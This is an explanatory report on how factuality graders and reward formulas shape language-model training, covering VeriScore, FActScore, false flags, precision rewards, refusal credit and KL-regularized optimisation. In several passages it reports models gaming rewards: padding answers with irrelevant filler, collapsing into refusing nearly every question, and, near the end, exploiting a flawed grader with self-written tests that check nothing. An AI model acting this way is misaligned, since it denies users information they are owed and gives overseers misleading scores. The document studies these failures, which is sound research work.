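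An answer can also combine sources. If the page gives 1911 as the opening year and an obituary gives 1909 as the year the architect died, the architect never saw the museum open. A grader that reads each text separately will find no support for this conclusion. VeriScore considers all the search results together, but Song and colleagues report that annotators left some claims unsettled because no result confirmed the connection between their parts. Annotators also disagree about inferences. In 16 per cent of the cases where two of Min and colleagues' annotators labelled the same fact differently, the fact was highly likely but Wikipedia didn't state it directly.

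Finally, sources can conflict. Suppose a leaflet gives the closing time as five o'clock and the website gives six. VeriScore treats either time as unsupported, because one result backs it and another contradicts it. Such conflicts affected only 7 of the 320 claims in Song and colleagues' sample. For FActScore, Min and colleagues assume that the source never conflicts with itself, though they found a diplomat whose dates in office differ between the text and a table on the same Wikipedia page. An answer can avoid the problem by reporting both times and their sources, which is more useful to the reader but gives the grader two claims to check instead of one.

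### Extracting claims and choosing evidence

FActScore, VeriScore and SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) all check an answer claim by claim, but they differ at almost every step. The description of SAFE here comes from Song and colleagues, who propose VeriScore as an improvement on it.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it extracts | Every short statement of fact | Every short statement, reworded to remove vague references | Only verifiable claims about an event or state |
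| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search, up to ten results |
| Relevance check | By human annotators, not by the automatic version | Yes, by a language model | No |
| What human annotators marked | Supported, not supported or irrelevant | Evaluation used FActScore's biography data | Which list of claims had less unverifiable content; whether results support, contradict or leave a claim open |

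How claims are extracted affects the score before anyone looks for evidence. Song and colleagues found that SAFE divided one remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is among the best Napoleonic museums in the world. A single opinion can therefore count several times. VeriScore leaves out advice, fiction and opinions, and *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster method built on it, also scores only verifiable claims.

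Annotators preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. However, Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money. The check might have removed some of the trivial claims that annotators disliked, but Song and colleagues found that it also removes verifiable claims, so including it could have introduced a different fault.

Under FActScore's instructions, annotators mark a fact as irrelevant, without checking it, if it is clearly unrelated to the request. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, reports that annotators in the released data skip a whole sentence if it is irrelevant. FActScore's published figures match the number of supported facts divided by all facts, including the irrelevant ones, so irrelevant facts still lower an answer's score. For Perplexity, annotators marked 14.8 facts irrelevant and 11.1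 not supported for every 64.9 they marked supported. That gives the published score of 71.5 per cent, whereas leaving out the irrelevant facts would give 85.4 per cent.

Annotators marked some of those facts as irrelevant only because they had already judged a related fact unsupported. For example, they found no support for one performer's appearance in a certain programme, so they marked the explanation that the programme is a TV show as irrelevant. An answer that explains its claims can therefore lose more from one unsupported statement than an answer that doesn't explain them.

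The choice of evidence can matter even more. Amatya and colleagues took biographies written by a Llama model that had received no factuality training and checked the same claims twice with the same grader. Average factual precision was 35 per cent when the evidence came from web search and 14 per cent when it came only from the person's Wikipedia article.

The grader may also miss evidence that is in the source. Min and colleagues examined 30 errors by a ChatGPT grader that worked from retrieved Wikipedia passages. In 70 per cent of cases, the passages contained no direct evidence about the claim. The grader misjudged the claim despite having the right passage in only one case. A more capable grader would avoid few of these errors unless it also received better passages.

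### How labelling instructions become part of the reward

Developers compare the grader's verdicts with human calibration labels and adjust the grader where the two differ. They can reword its prompt, change how much evidence a claim needs to pass, or train the grader on the labels.

OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers, describes how to refine a grader's prompt. Developers collect answers of varying quality, have experts grade them, and check that the grader ranks them in the same order as the experts. When the grader gets an edge case wrong, they add the case to the test and change the prompt. OpenAI is withdrawing the graders along with the evaluation and fine-tuning workflows they support, but the procedure can be used without them.

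Using a small Llama-based grader, FActScore estimated that 56.6 per cent of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies were supported, while human annotators found support for 42.5 per cent. Min and colleagues made the grader stricter by adding a second test, which estimates how probable the wording of a fact is given the source, and accepting a fact only if it passed both. The estimate fell to 41.1 per cent, close to the human figure.

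A grader can come close to the human average and still misjudge individual claims. The ChatGPT grader missed the human average for InstructGPT by 5.1 points, while the stricter Llama grader missed it by 1.4. Yet the ChatGPT grader was better at identifying unsupported facts, with an F1 score of 87.5 against 83.2. (F1 combines the share of unsupported facts that a grader catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) Wrongly flagged and wrongly accepted facts cancel out over many biographies, but not within a particular answer during training, so a grader that supplies a reward needs to agree with human labels on each claim.

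Instructions are harder to change once a grader has been trained on labels that follow them. Zhang and colleagues had o3, an OpenAI model, compare 33,000 pairs of answers using written criteria, including the rule against going beyond the supplied context. They trained a reward model on o3's choices, then used it to train policies with PPO. To change the rule at that stage, developers have to label the pairs again, because the rule is now part of how the reward model scores answers and can't be edited as text.

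The way annotators' votes are combined also affects the reward. Suppose one annotator finds a passage that supports a claim and two others find nothing relevant. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) would label the claim "supported", because it gives a judgement backed by evidence precedence over a failure to find any. Song and colleagues use the majority vote, so they would label the claim unsettled and therefore unsupported. The first rule favours facts that are hard to find, while the second gives a policy a reason to leave them out. Either rule can be sensible. The majority vote suited Song and colleagues because their annotators all saw the same search results, so a lone vote was more likely to be a misreading.

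### Why false flags favour short answers

A false flag is an unsupported verdict on a claim that the evidence does back. To estimate how often VeriScore makes this mistake, one can use the audit by Amatya and colleagues. Two of them independently labelled a sample of 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and they agreed with each other about the web evidence on 203. Their published percentages imply approximately these counts:

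| VeriScore's verdict | Annotators: supported | Annotators: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 118 | 4 |
| Unsupported | 28 | 53 |

VeriScore was right about 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. It wrongly rejected 28 of the 146 supported claims (19 per cent) and wrongly accepted 4 of the 57 unsupported ones (7 per cent).

The rate in ordinary use would differ from 19 per cent because the researchers sampled equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and the table leaves out claims on which the annotators disagreed. VeriScore accepts only about 35 per cent of the claims in a typical biography. If its verdicts were equally reliable there, it would wrongly flag about 40 per cent of supported claims.

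Much lower rates still put long answers at a disadvantage. If a grader wrongly flags each supported claim with probability p, and the errors are independent, then an answer with n supported claims receives at least one false flag with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| False-flag rate | Answer with 3 claims | Answer with 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 64% |
| 19% | 47% | 99% |

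Suppose the reward deducts one point if the grader flags anything, and the grader wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound claims. The answer with 20 sound claims loses 0.64 points on average, and the one with 3 loses 0.14. The 17 extra claims must add at least half a point elsewhere in the reward, or the policy will score higher by leaving them out. The gap is larger if the reward deducts a point for every flag, with average losses of 1 point and 0.15 points.

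If answers are scored by factual precision, best-of-N sampling would still tend to choose a short answer when the candidates include both short and long ones. Both kinds score 95 per cent on average, but the short answer has a perfect score 86 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the long one.

In practice the errors cluster. If a search finds nothing about an obscure person, for example, the grader may wrongly flag every claim about them. Clustering narrows the gap between long and short answers in the chance of a flag. If the grader flagged either all of an answer's claims or none, both answers would have a 5 per cent chance of a flag. But adding a claim can't lower the chance that the grader flags something, so these errors never make a reward that punishes any flag favour the longer answer.

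### What agreement figures measure

Published agreement figures are mostly between 75 and 95 per cent, but they describe different tasks.

| Study | Comparison | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | o3 with the majority of three people | Choose the better of two answers | 81% |
| Amatya and colleagues | VeriScore with two annotators' shared verdict | Judge one claim | 84% |
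| Amatya and colleagues | One annotator with the other | Judge one claim | 78% |
| Song and colleagues | All three annotators | Judge one claim | 82% |
| Min and colleagues | One annotator with another | Judge one fact | 88–96% |
| *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* | Two new annotators with the original label | Judge one claim, given the passage | 94% |

Zhang and colleagues recruited people who had studied journalism and gave them 100 pairs of answers from each of three tasks. The annotators agreed with o3 on 77 per cent of pairs for questions answered from web pages, 83 per cent for restaurant descriptions and 82 per cent for news summaries. Two judges choosing at random would agree on half the pairs. The annotators also weighed comprehensiveness, verbosity and, for the web questions, citation of sources, so the average agreement of 81 per cent does not measure how well o3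 detects unsupported claims.

The 94 per cent agreement in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* comes from 50 claims for which the new annotators received the passage the original annotators had used. It shows that people read a given passage in much the same way, but it doesn't measure whether they would have found the same passage themselves.

VeriScore agreed with one annotator on 80 per cent of claims and with the other on 75 per cent, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The 84 per cent figure covers only claims on which the annotators agreed, which are probably the easier ones, so it can't be compared directly with how often they agreed with each other.

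Raw agreement also depends on how varied the labels are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In one experiment in *ragR* (2026), which presents software for evaluating answers based on retrieved documents, two people rated all 30 answers as fully relevant. The grader agreed with them 90 per cent of the time, yet kappa was 0. The experiment can't show whether the grader would notice an irrelevant answer, because a grader that gave every answer the top rating without reading it would have agreed with the two people completely. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, kappa was 0.65 between VeriScore and the shared verdicts, and 0.50 between the two annotators.

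A grader can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared experts' reasons for preferring one answer with those of language models. In one example, the user wanted advertisements of under 100 characters, and the experts preferred the answer that kept to the limit. The model o3-mini chose the same answer without checking the length, partly because the answer's heading included "Under 100 Characters". The larger o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons.

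The best of 19 models recovered only about 40 per cent of the human reasons. The test somewhat understates the models' ability, because they could list only a fixed number of reasons, such as five, while the experts had up to seven. Even so, the example shows how a grader could match its calibration labels and fail later. A policy could learn to write the heading without keeping to the limit, and a grader like o3-mini might not detect this.

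### People or graders with search?

Using human labels as the standard assumes that people find the errors. Huang and colleagues tested this by having PhD-level specialists check claims from research reports in their own fields. They hid some claims with known answers among the others. A fifth of the hidden claims were supported, and the rest contained planted errors. The specialists judged 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims correctly.

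Someone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored about 80 per cent. The specialists must have missed at least about a quarter of the planted errors, and about half if they judged every supported claim correctly. The errors imitated real model failures, such as misreading a source, generalising too far or making a claim overconfident by dropping a qualifier. Planted errors may be harder or easier to find than natural ones, so the figure is not an estimate of how often experts mislabel ordinary claims.

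The specialists then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of search agents, which are language models that search for sources on their own. After four rounds with progressively stronger agents, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9 per cent. The improvement came from the specialists and agents together, and the extra attention to each claim may also have helped. It suggests that people are better at judging a documented argument about a claim than at checking the claim from scratch. Huang and colleagues also note that checking a single claim from scratch can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds of claims.

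Supporters of graders that search the web could argue that when a grader and a human label differ, the label is often wrong. An outdated reference source can also cause such errors. If a grader with web search correctly accepts a memoir that Wikipedia does not mention, a comparison with Wikipedia-based labels will count its verdict as an error. A developer who tunes the grader to match those labels will teach it to flag supported claims as unsupported.

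Human labels are still necessary for finding faults that graders share. The audit of VeriScore found that it tends to reject supported claims, which its own scores could not have shown. For training, OpenAI advises developers to compare a grader's scores with expert human evaluations, because a policy that has learned to exploit the grader will score well with it but poorly with the experts. A second grader might miss the exploit if it has the same weakness.

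These labels also need to be updated as the policy changes. In FActScore, the stricter Llama grader was within 0.4 points of the human score on ChatGPT's biographies, but it gave Perplexity's 61.6 per cent where people gave 71.5, so it wrongly flagged more claims than it wrongly accepted. A policy that learns to search, or just to write differently, can make a calibrated grader inaccurate in the same way.

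Huang and colleagues therefore treat labels as open to revision. An agent that disagrees with a label must submit evidence. Before the agent receives a score, an auditor, who may be a person or another agent, decides whether its case is stronger than the recorded one. A persuasive but mistaken agent could still move the labels in its own favour, so Huang and colleagues keep numbered versions and periodically retest the process on claims with known answers.

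## How factuality rewards encourage leaving things out

After a grader labels the claims in an answer, a formula turns the labels into a score. The formula determines whether adding an uncertain claim raises the expected score, so it can reward leaving things out even when every label is correct.

### What each formula rewards

Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the grader judges supported. Developers commonly use five formulas:

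- **Precision:** P = S/T.
- **Smoothed precision:** S/(1 + T), which also avoids dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims.
- **Recall at K:** R = min(1, S/K), where K is a target number of supported claims.
- **F1@K:** 2PR/(P + R), the harmonic mean of precision and recall at K.
- **Detail term:** log(1 + S).

Suppose answer A makes 3 claims, all supported, and answer B makes 12, of which 10 are supported. Adding a claim to answer A raises its expected score only if the claim's chance of passing the grader exceeds the value in the last column.

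| Formula | Answer A | Answer B | A new claim in A pays if its chance of support exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.83 | Never pays |
| Smoothed precision | 0.75 | 0.77 | 75% |
| Recall at 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0% |
| F1@10 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 23% |
| Detail term | 1.39 | 2.40 | 0% |

A new claim raises expected precision only if it is more likely to be supported than the answer's average claim. Answer A already has perfect precision, so another claim can lower it but not raise it. Smoothing adds the equivalent of one unsupported claim to every answer, and its effect shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.50, one with ten scores 0.91 and one with fifty scores 0.98, so almost all the reward for detail comes from the first ten claims.

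F1@K has the opposite weakness and can reward adding doubtful claims. Until an answer has K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of support exceeds half the current score. In answer A, even a claim that is probably wrong can raise the expected score. The detail term doesn't penalize unsupported claims, so developers have to combine it with a formula that does.

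None of the five formulas accounts for which facts an answer should include. B would get the same scores if its ten supported claims left out the one fact the user asked for. K is only a count, often the median number of claims in the answers being compared. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies with different values of K, average F1@K was 0.44 at K = 5 and 0.33 at K = 29. The lower K came from a pool that included five versions of a model that answers in a few words. A pool of terse models therefore lowers the standard for completeness.

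### Trading recall for precision

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model, with several factuality rewards. One reward, which works much like precision, averaged a small grader's truthfulness scores over the claims in an answer. On LongWiki, a test of long factual answers, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but recall at 32 fell from 0.661 to 0.369. On two other tests, LongFact and Factory, recall rose slightly, but the trained model's answers won only 36.8 and 15.3 per cent of comparisons with the original model's.

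Li and colleagues' remedy is to reward particular facts. They sampled eight answers to each question from the original model, kept the claims that Wikipedia supported, and removed duplicates and unimportant items. They then rewarded the policy for the share of this list that it included in its answer. When truthfulness and the list each had half the factuality weight, LongWiki precision was 0.552 and recall was 0.681, both higher than the original model's. But the list contains only facts that the original model produced at least once, so the policy gets no credit for adding a needed point that the original model always left out.

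In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter reward, giving 1 point to an answer whose claims were all supported and 0 to any other. They deducted up to 0.2 for low information density and another 0.2 for faulty formatting. If each claim independently has a 95 per cent chance of being supported, an answer with 3 claims averages 0.66 points even after the full density penalty, while one with 12 averages at most 0.54.

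The table gives results for Qwen3-4B when the grader checked only the final answer. The third figure in each row is the product of the first two.

| Test and model | Claims per answer | Share supported | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, before training | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 |
| LongFact, after training | 11.2 | 96.2% | 10.8 |
| FActScore biographies, before training | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 |
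| FActScore biographies, after training | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 |

On LongFact, the model's precision rose by 6 points, but the number of supported claims fell by almost half. In another version, where the grader checked a summary of the model's reasoning, training reduced the total number of claims but increased the number of supported ones. After training, the model made 8.0 claims per biography, of which 75.7 per cent, or about 6.1, were supported. These counts do not show how many of the lost claims readers needed.

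Wang and colleagues tried two ways to restore detail. The first rewarded answers for the number of claims they made relative to the original model's answer. This made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the rewards they compared. The second rewarded answers that a language model judged more informative than the original model's, but it barely increased the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original answers contained so many errors that the judging model kept choosing the shorter, more accurate ones.

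### Rewarding detail without relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, combined three terms to prevent this. The reward is −1 for a malformed answer and otherwise

S/(1 + T) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, 0 if not).

The third term is meant to reward relevance and general quality. Chen and colleagues added it after seeing how an early model answered a question about who Leon Wildes was. The model said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

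They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and first fine-tuned it on reasoning examples, using the answer with the highest precision out of ten for each prompt. This raised average precision on six tests from 45.0 to 55.9 per cent but reduced supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. Selecting for precision is likely to shorten answers, but the switch to a reasoning format may also have contributed to the drop. They then trained the model with a version of GRPO on about 4,000 questions. VeriScore labelled the claims, and GPT-4o compared the finished models' answers with the original model's.

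| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Smoothed precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| With detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| With relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| With both | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
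| With both, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Smoothed precision alone did not shorten the answers. The model's starting precision is a more likely reason than smoothing, which makes little difference to an answer with some thirty claims. The model began at about 56 per cent, so adding any claim safer than that raised its score, and general statements that are easy to verify are among the safest. Rewarding precision can therefore shorten an answer when the model has nothing safe to add and pad it when it does. In both cases, the answer may leave out the harder facts the user asked for.

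The falling win rates fit this explanation. Adding the detail term increased precision and the number of supported claims, but the model won fewer comparisons. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant. In Li and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models rewarded for covering listed facts had high win rates, which suggests that the kind of detail matters more than the amount.

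Chen and colleagues' main model was trained with the relevance term but no separate detail term. Its precision is 23.1 points higher than the original model's, and it makes 23 per cent more supported claims. These gains are large, but VeriScore was used both to train the model and to measure the results, though with a different underlying model each time. The relevance reward and the win rate also both depend on whether a new answer beats the original model's. No people checked the answers, so the study doesn't show how many needed facts the answers still omit.

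### An independent reproduction

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for factuality training, including Chen and colleagues' method, which they call FactGRPO. They first followed each method's original set-up as closely as they could, but could not fully reproduce any of them.

| Method | What training rewards | Result in the original set-up |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | In pairs of factual answers, the one with higher precision | Factuality gain reproduced; win rate was 37.7%, against a published 51.2% |
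| FactAlign | Answers with F1@100 above the model's own average | Released model gained 2.7 points; retrained model lost 2.6 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, with some credit for declining | Published gain reproduced, but the released model declined 93% of questions |
| FactGRPO | The three-term reward above | Precision rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points on two tests; supported claims fell |
| FAITH | Short answers and refusals that match an estimate of what the model knows | Average gain was 0.33 points, against a published 1.20; the model almost never declined |

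FactAlign's released model shows that a factuality reward need not shorten answers. Its answers contained about as many claims as those of the model it started from, with 6 per cent more supported claims and 19 per cent fewer unsupported ones. The retraining that did worse used a smaller model and omitted some of the original training data.

Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and compared the results on two sets of short questions and two sets of long-answer prompts. None of the methods significantly outperformed the original model overall. The biography results show how little you can tell about an answer from its precision.

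| Method | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision after filtering for relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH has the highest precision because its answers contain almost no information. Its replies to long-form prompts shrink to about one word, and its biographies average 3 words, down from 274. The answers were already that short after the earlier fine-tuning on brief reference answers, so reinforcement learning did not cause the change. FLAME's supported claims also declined before its precision-based training. These results show that precision does not penalise omission, but they do not show that a precision reward taught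 these models to omit things.

The only other significant gain was a 0.017 increase in FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies after relevance filtering. It was no longer significant when K was 23 instead of 20.

### Supported claims about something else

Amatya and colleagues call a claim filler if the evidence supports it but it doesn't address the prompt. About 36 per cent of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, an early version of the model said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the smoothed precision term. A plain admission of ignorance would have scored 0 because it contains no claims, and a relevance bonus of at most 0.1 can't make up the difference.

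However, this run gives no sign that the fault in the reward taught the model to add filler. Every method that answered at length had filler in 36 to 46 per cent of its biographies. FactGRPO averaged 1.1 filler claims per biography (all supported claims minus the relevant ones), compared with 1.4 for the untrained model.

For all methods that gave long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims cut precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual requests. These drops are upper bounds because Amatya and colleagues' audit found that only 55 per cent of the claims the automatic filter removed were irrelevant, while 99 per cent of those it kept were relevant.

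The main limit of the reproduction is how little training it used. FactGRPO received 400 of the roughly 3,700 steps in the published training, and the researchers trained a small add-on to the network (a LoRA adapter) instead of all its weights, so the result cannot refute Chen and colleagues' gains. The other methods also received less training than in their original papers, and Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once on the common benchmark. A different base model or a longer run could change the ranking.

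### Credit for declining to answer

A model can also avoid unsupported claims by declining to answer. This is right when the question has no answer or when the model's best guess would probably mislead the user. But when the model could have reliably answered all or part of the question, declining leaves out information it could have given.

Where a reward draws this line depends on three numbers. Suppose a correct answer earns c, declining earns a and a wrong answer earns w. If the model's chance of being right is p, attempting an answer pays more than declining when

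p > (a − w) / (c − w).

| Scoring scheme | Correct | Declining | Wrong | Attempting pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for declining | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, short answers | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| Equal reward and penalty | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Heavy penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

The right threshold depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user. A 90 per cent threshold may suit a question about drug doses and be far too high for a film recommendation. But training does not always produce a policy that applies the threshold to each question separately.

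Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, which it answered correctly about 70 per cent of the time. They predicted that the model would stop answering once the penalty for errors passed p/(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy, or about 2.3 here. In both runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up attempting at most 3 per cent of new problems. A policy that judged each problem separately would still have answered those it nearly always solved. In the only run with a penalty of about 3, slightly above the predicted limit, the model kept answering. Their explanation is that a policy can improve during training, which raises the penalty at which it would stop answering.

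*KARL* (2026) describes how such a collapse can become permanent. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain only wrong answers and refusals. Refusals score higher in these groups, so they become more common until every answer in a group is a refusal. GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from.

One proposed remedy bases the reward for declining to answer on how hard the question is. In *TIAR* (2026), refusals earn +1 when every attempt in the group fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. This leaves the threshold at 50 per cent but strengthens the signal on either side of it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) favours an approach close to that of Damani and colleagues, who reward correct answers and also score how well the model's stated confidence matches the outcome. The user then gets an answer and an indication of how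 confident the model is in it.

KnowRL reports accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, only for the questions that the model attempts, so the score doesn't show how often the model declines. The original model declined 10.2 per cent of 500 questions and got 9 right, for an accuracy of 2.0 per cent among those it attempted. The released KnowRL model declined 93 per cent and got 2 right, yet its accuracy rose to 5.7 per cent. Wrong answers fell from 440 to 33, which is a fair defence of the model's caution despite the loss of seven correct answers, but the higher accuracy doesn't mean that the model can answer more questions correctly.

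Whether a policy learns to refuse depends on the training setup as well as the reward. When Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL with the paper's settings, including an initial round of fine-tuning on examples, refusals stayed near 0.2 per cent. Runs without that first stage, or with the higher learning rate in the released code, ended with 97 to 100 per cent refusals. In one test, the first stage cut refusals from 22.7 to 3.7 per cent, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer refusals to reward.

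Some training produces useful caution. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, wrong answers from Wang and colleagues' Qwen3-4B model fell from 65.9 to 18.8 per cent while correct answers rose from 33.7 to 41.2 per cent, so refusals mostly replaced errors. The caution depended on the prompt, though. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to admit ignorance in half the training prompts. When they removed it from the test questions, the model no longer identified any unanswerable question.

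For long answers, a model's factuality score depends on how the evaluation treats answers that make no claims. Wang and colleagues count them as fully correct. Their trained model declined about 30 per cent of biography requests, so refusals could account for about 30 percentage points of the 44 per cent of biographies counted as correct. Amatya and colleagues give such answers a precision of zero. Excluding them would raise FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact from 10 to 78 per cent.

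A partial answer can also skip part of a question without saying so. Suppose a user asks when a museum opened and who designed it, and the model can correctly name only the architect. It can give the name and stop, or it can add that it doesn't know the opening year. The second answer is more useful because the reader learns what is missing. Wang and colleagues' grader treats disclaimers as statements that need no support, so both answers would pass its factuality check equally, and that check would not encourage the policy to disclose the gap.

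## How a bias passes from the reward to the trained model

A bias in the reward affects users only if training changes what the policy writes, because they see the policy's answers and not the scores. The usual training objective, the expected score minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution, and under it a bias that has little effect on one comparison can determine almost every answer.

### The policy that training aims at

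For each prompt x, the policy that maximises this objective gives an answer y the probability

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The symbols are those of the training objective, except for Z(x), the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, credit the result to several earlier papers. To check it, solve the formula for R and put the result back into the objective, which becomes

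J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, no other policy does as well. For any two answers to the same prompt Z(x) cancels, which leaves

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((R₁ − R₂)/β).

Suppose the reference policy leaves out a needed point in 20 per cent of its answers, and the reward model scores these partial answers 0.5 higher than the complete ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives the partial answer only a 62 per cent chance of being preferred in a single comparison. The odds of a partial answer start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. With β = 0.25, training multiplies them by exp(2), about 7.4, and the share of partial answers rises to 65 per cent. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(5), about 148, and the share rises to 97 per cent.

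A reward gap of 0.5 gives odds of exp(0.5), or about 1.65 to 1, in a single comparison. Optimising with β = 0.1 raises that ratio to the tenth power. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example with β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

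The table shows the final share of partial answers for the same 0.5 gap and different starting shares.

| Partial answers before training | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 65% | 97% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.07% | 1.5% |

### What the amount of carry-over depends on

Rescaling the reward scores has the same effect as changing β, so carry-over depends only on the ratio of the bias to β. You can therefore infer little about carry-over from a published β unless you also know how widely the scores vary.

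How large that ratio has to be depends on the starting share. Partial answers become the majority once the gap exceeds β times the logarithm of the starting odds against them. With a gap of 0.5, that happens when β falls below 0.36 for a starting share of 20 per cent, and below 0.11 for a share of 1 per cent. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the same condition on a toy problem with two good regions of answers, a common one that scored 0.75 and a rare one that scored 1.0. The formula predicted a switch from the common region to the rare one at β of about 0.132, and in their simulation the switch came between 0.15 and 0.10.

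Other things the reward favours can hide or cancel a bias. Suppose the same reward model also adds 0.7 to an answer's score for including the point that partial answers leave out, so that a complete answer now scores 0.2 higher overall. With β = 0.1, partial answers fall from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent, and someone who compared the policy before and after training would see only an improvement. Without the bias, partial answers would have fallen to 0.02 per cent, so the bias has carried over even though the behaviour it favours became rarer.

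If the reward gives partial and complete answers the same score, the optimal policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Such a reward therefore doesn't teach the policy to leave things out, but lowering the penalty won't make its answers more complete either.

The example assumes that all partial answers have one score and all complete answers another. In practice, scores vary within each group, and the formula then depends on each group's average of exp(R/β). When β is small, a few very high-scoring answers can dominate that average. A feature can therefore become more common after training because some answers with it score extremely well, even if their average score is unremarkable.

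Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum, and some developers use a different penalty or none. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in effect estimate the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the trained one. With that penalty, the optimum in the example would still have 65 per cent partial answers at β = 0.25, but 85 per cent instead of 97 at β = 0.1. With no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, so how strong a bias becomes depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps.

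### Features the policy rarely shows

A bias may never carry over if the policy almost never writes the answers that would benefit from it. Shang and colleagues prove a version of this. They compare training on a correct reward with training on one that is wrong only for a certain set of answers. The two policies stay within a distance ε of each other if the starting probability of those answers is at most

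2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)).

Δ is the largest error in the reward on those answers, T is the length of training, and B is a bound on the size of the numbers that represent each answer. The result holds even when every possible answer contributes to each update, because an improbable answer contributes in proportion to its probability. But T appears in the exponent, so the permitted probability shrinks very quickly as training gets longer. The proof also covers only a simplified policy with a single prompt.

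Rare answers turn up in long training runs. If a feature appears in one answer in 10,000 and training samples 16 answers to each of 4,000 prompts, the policy will write about six answers with that feature. If each of them scores far above the other answers to its prompt, training makes the feature more likely to appear again.

Training can make a behaviour common even if it never appeared in tests beforehand. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems, using a grader known to accept a test function that the model had written itself, so a function that tested nothing earned full marks. Before training, none of the model's answers on the evaluation problems exploited this flaw. After training without a KL penalty, 49.8 per cent did. The flaw was a fault in a program rather than a bias in a learned reward model, but the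 training process is the same.

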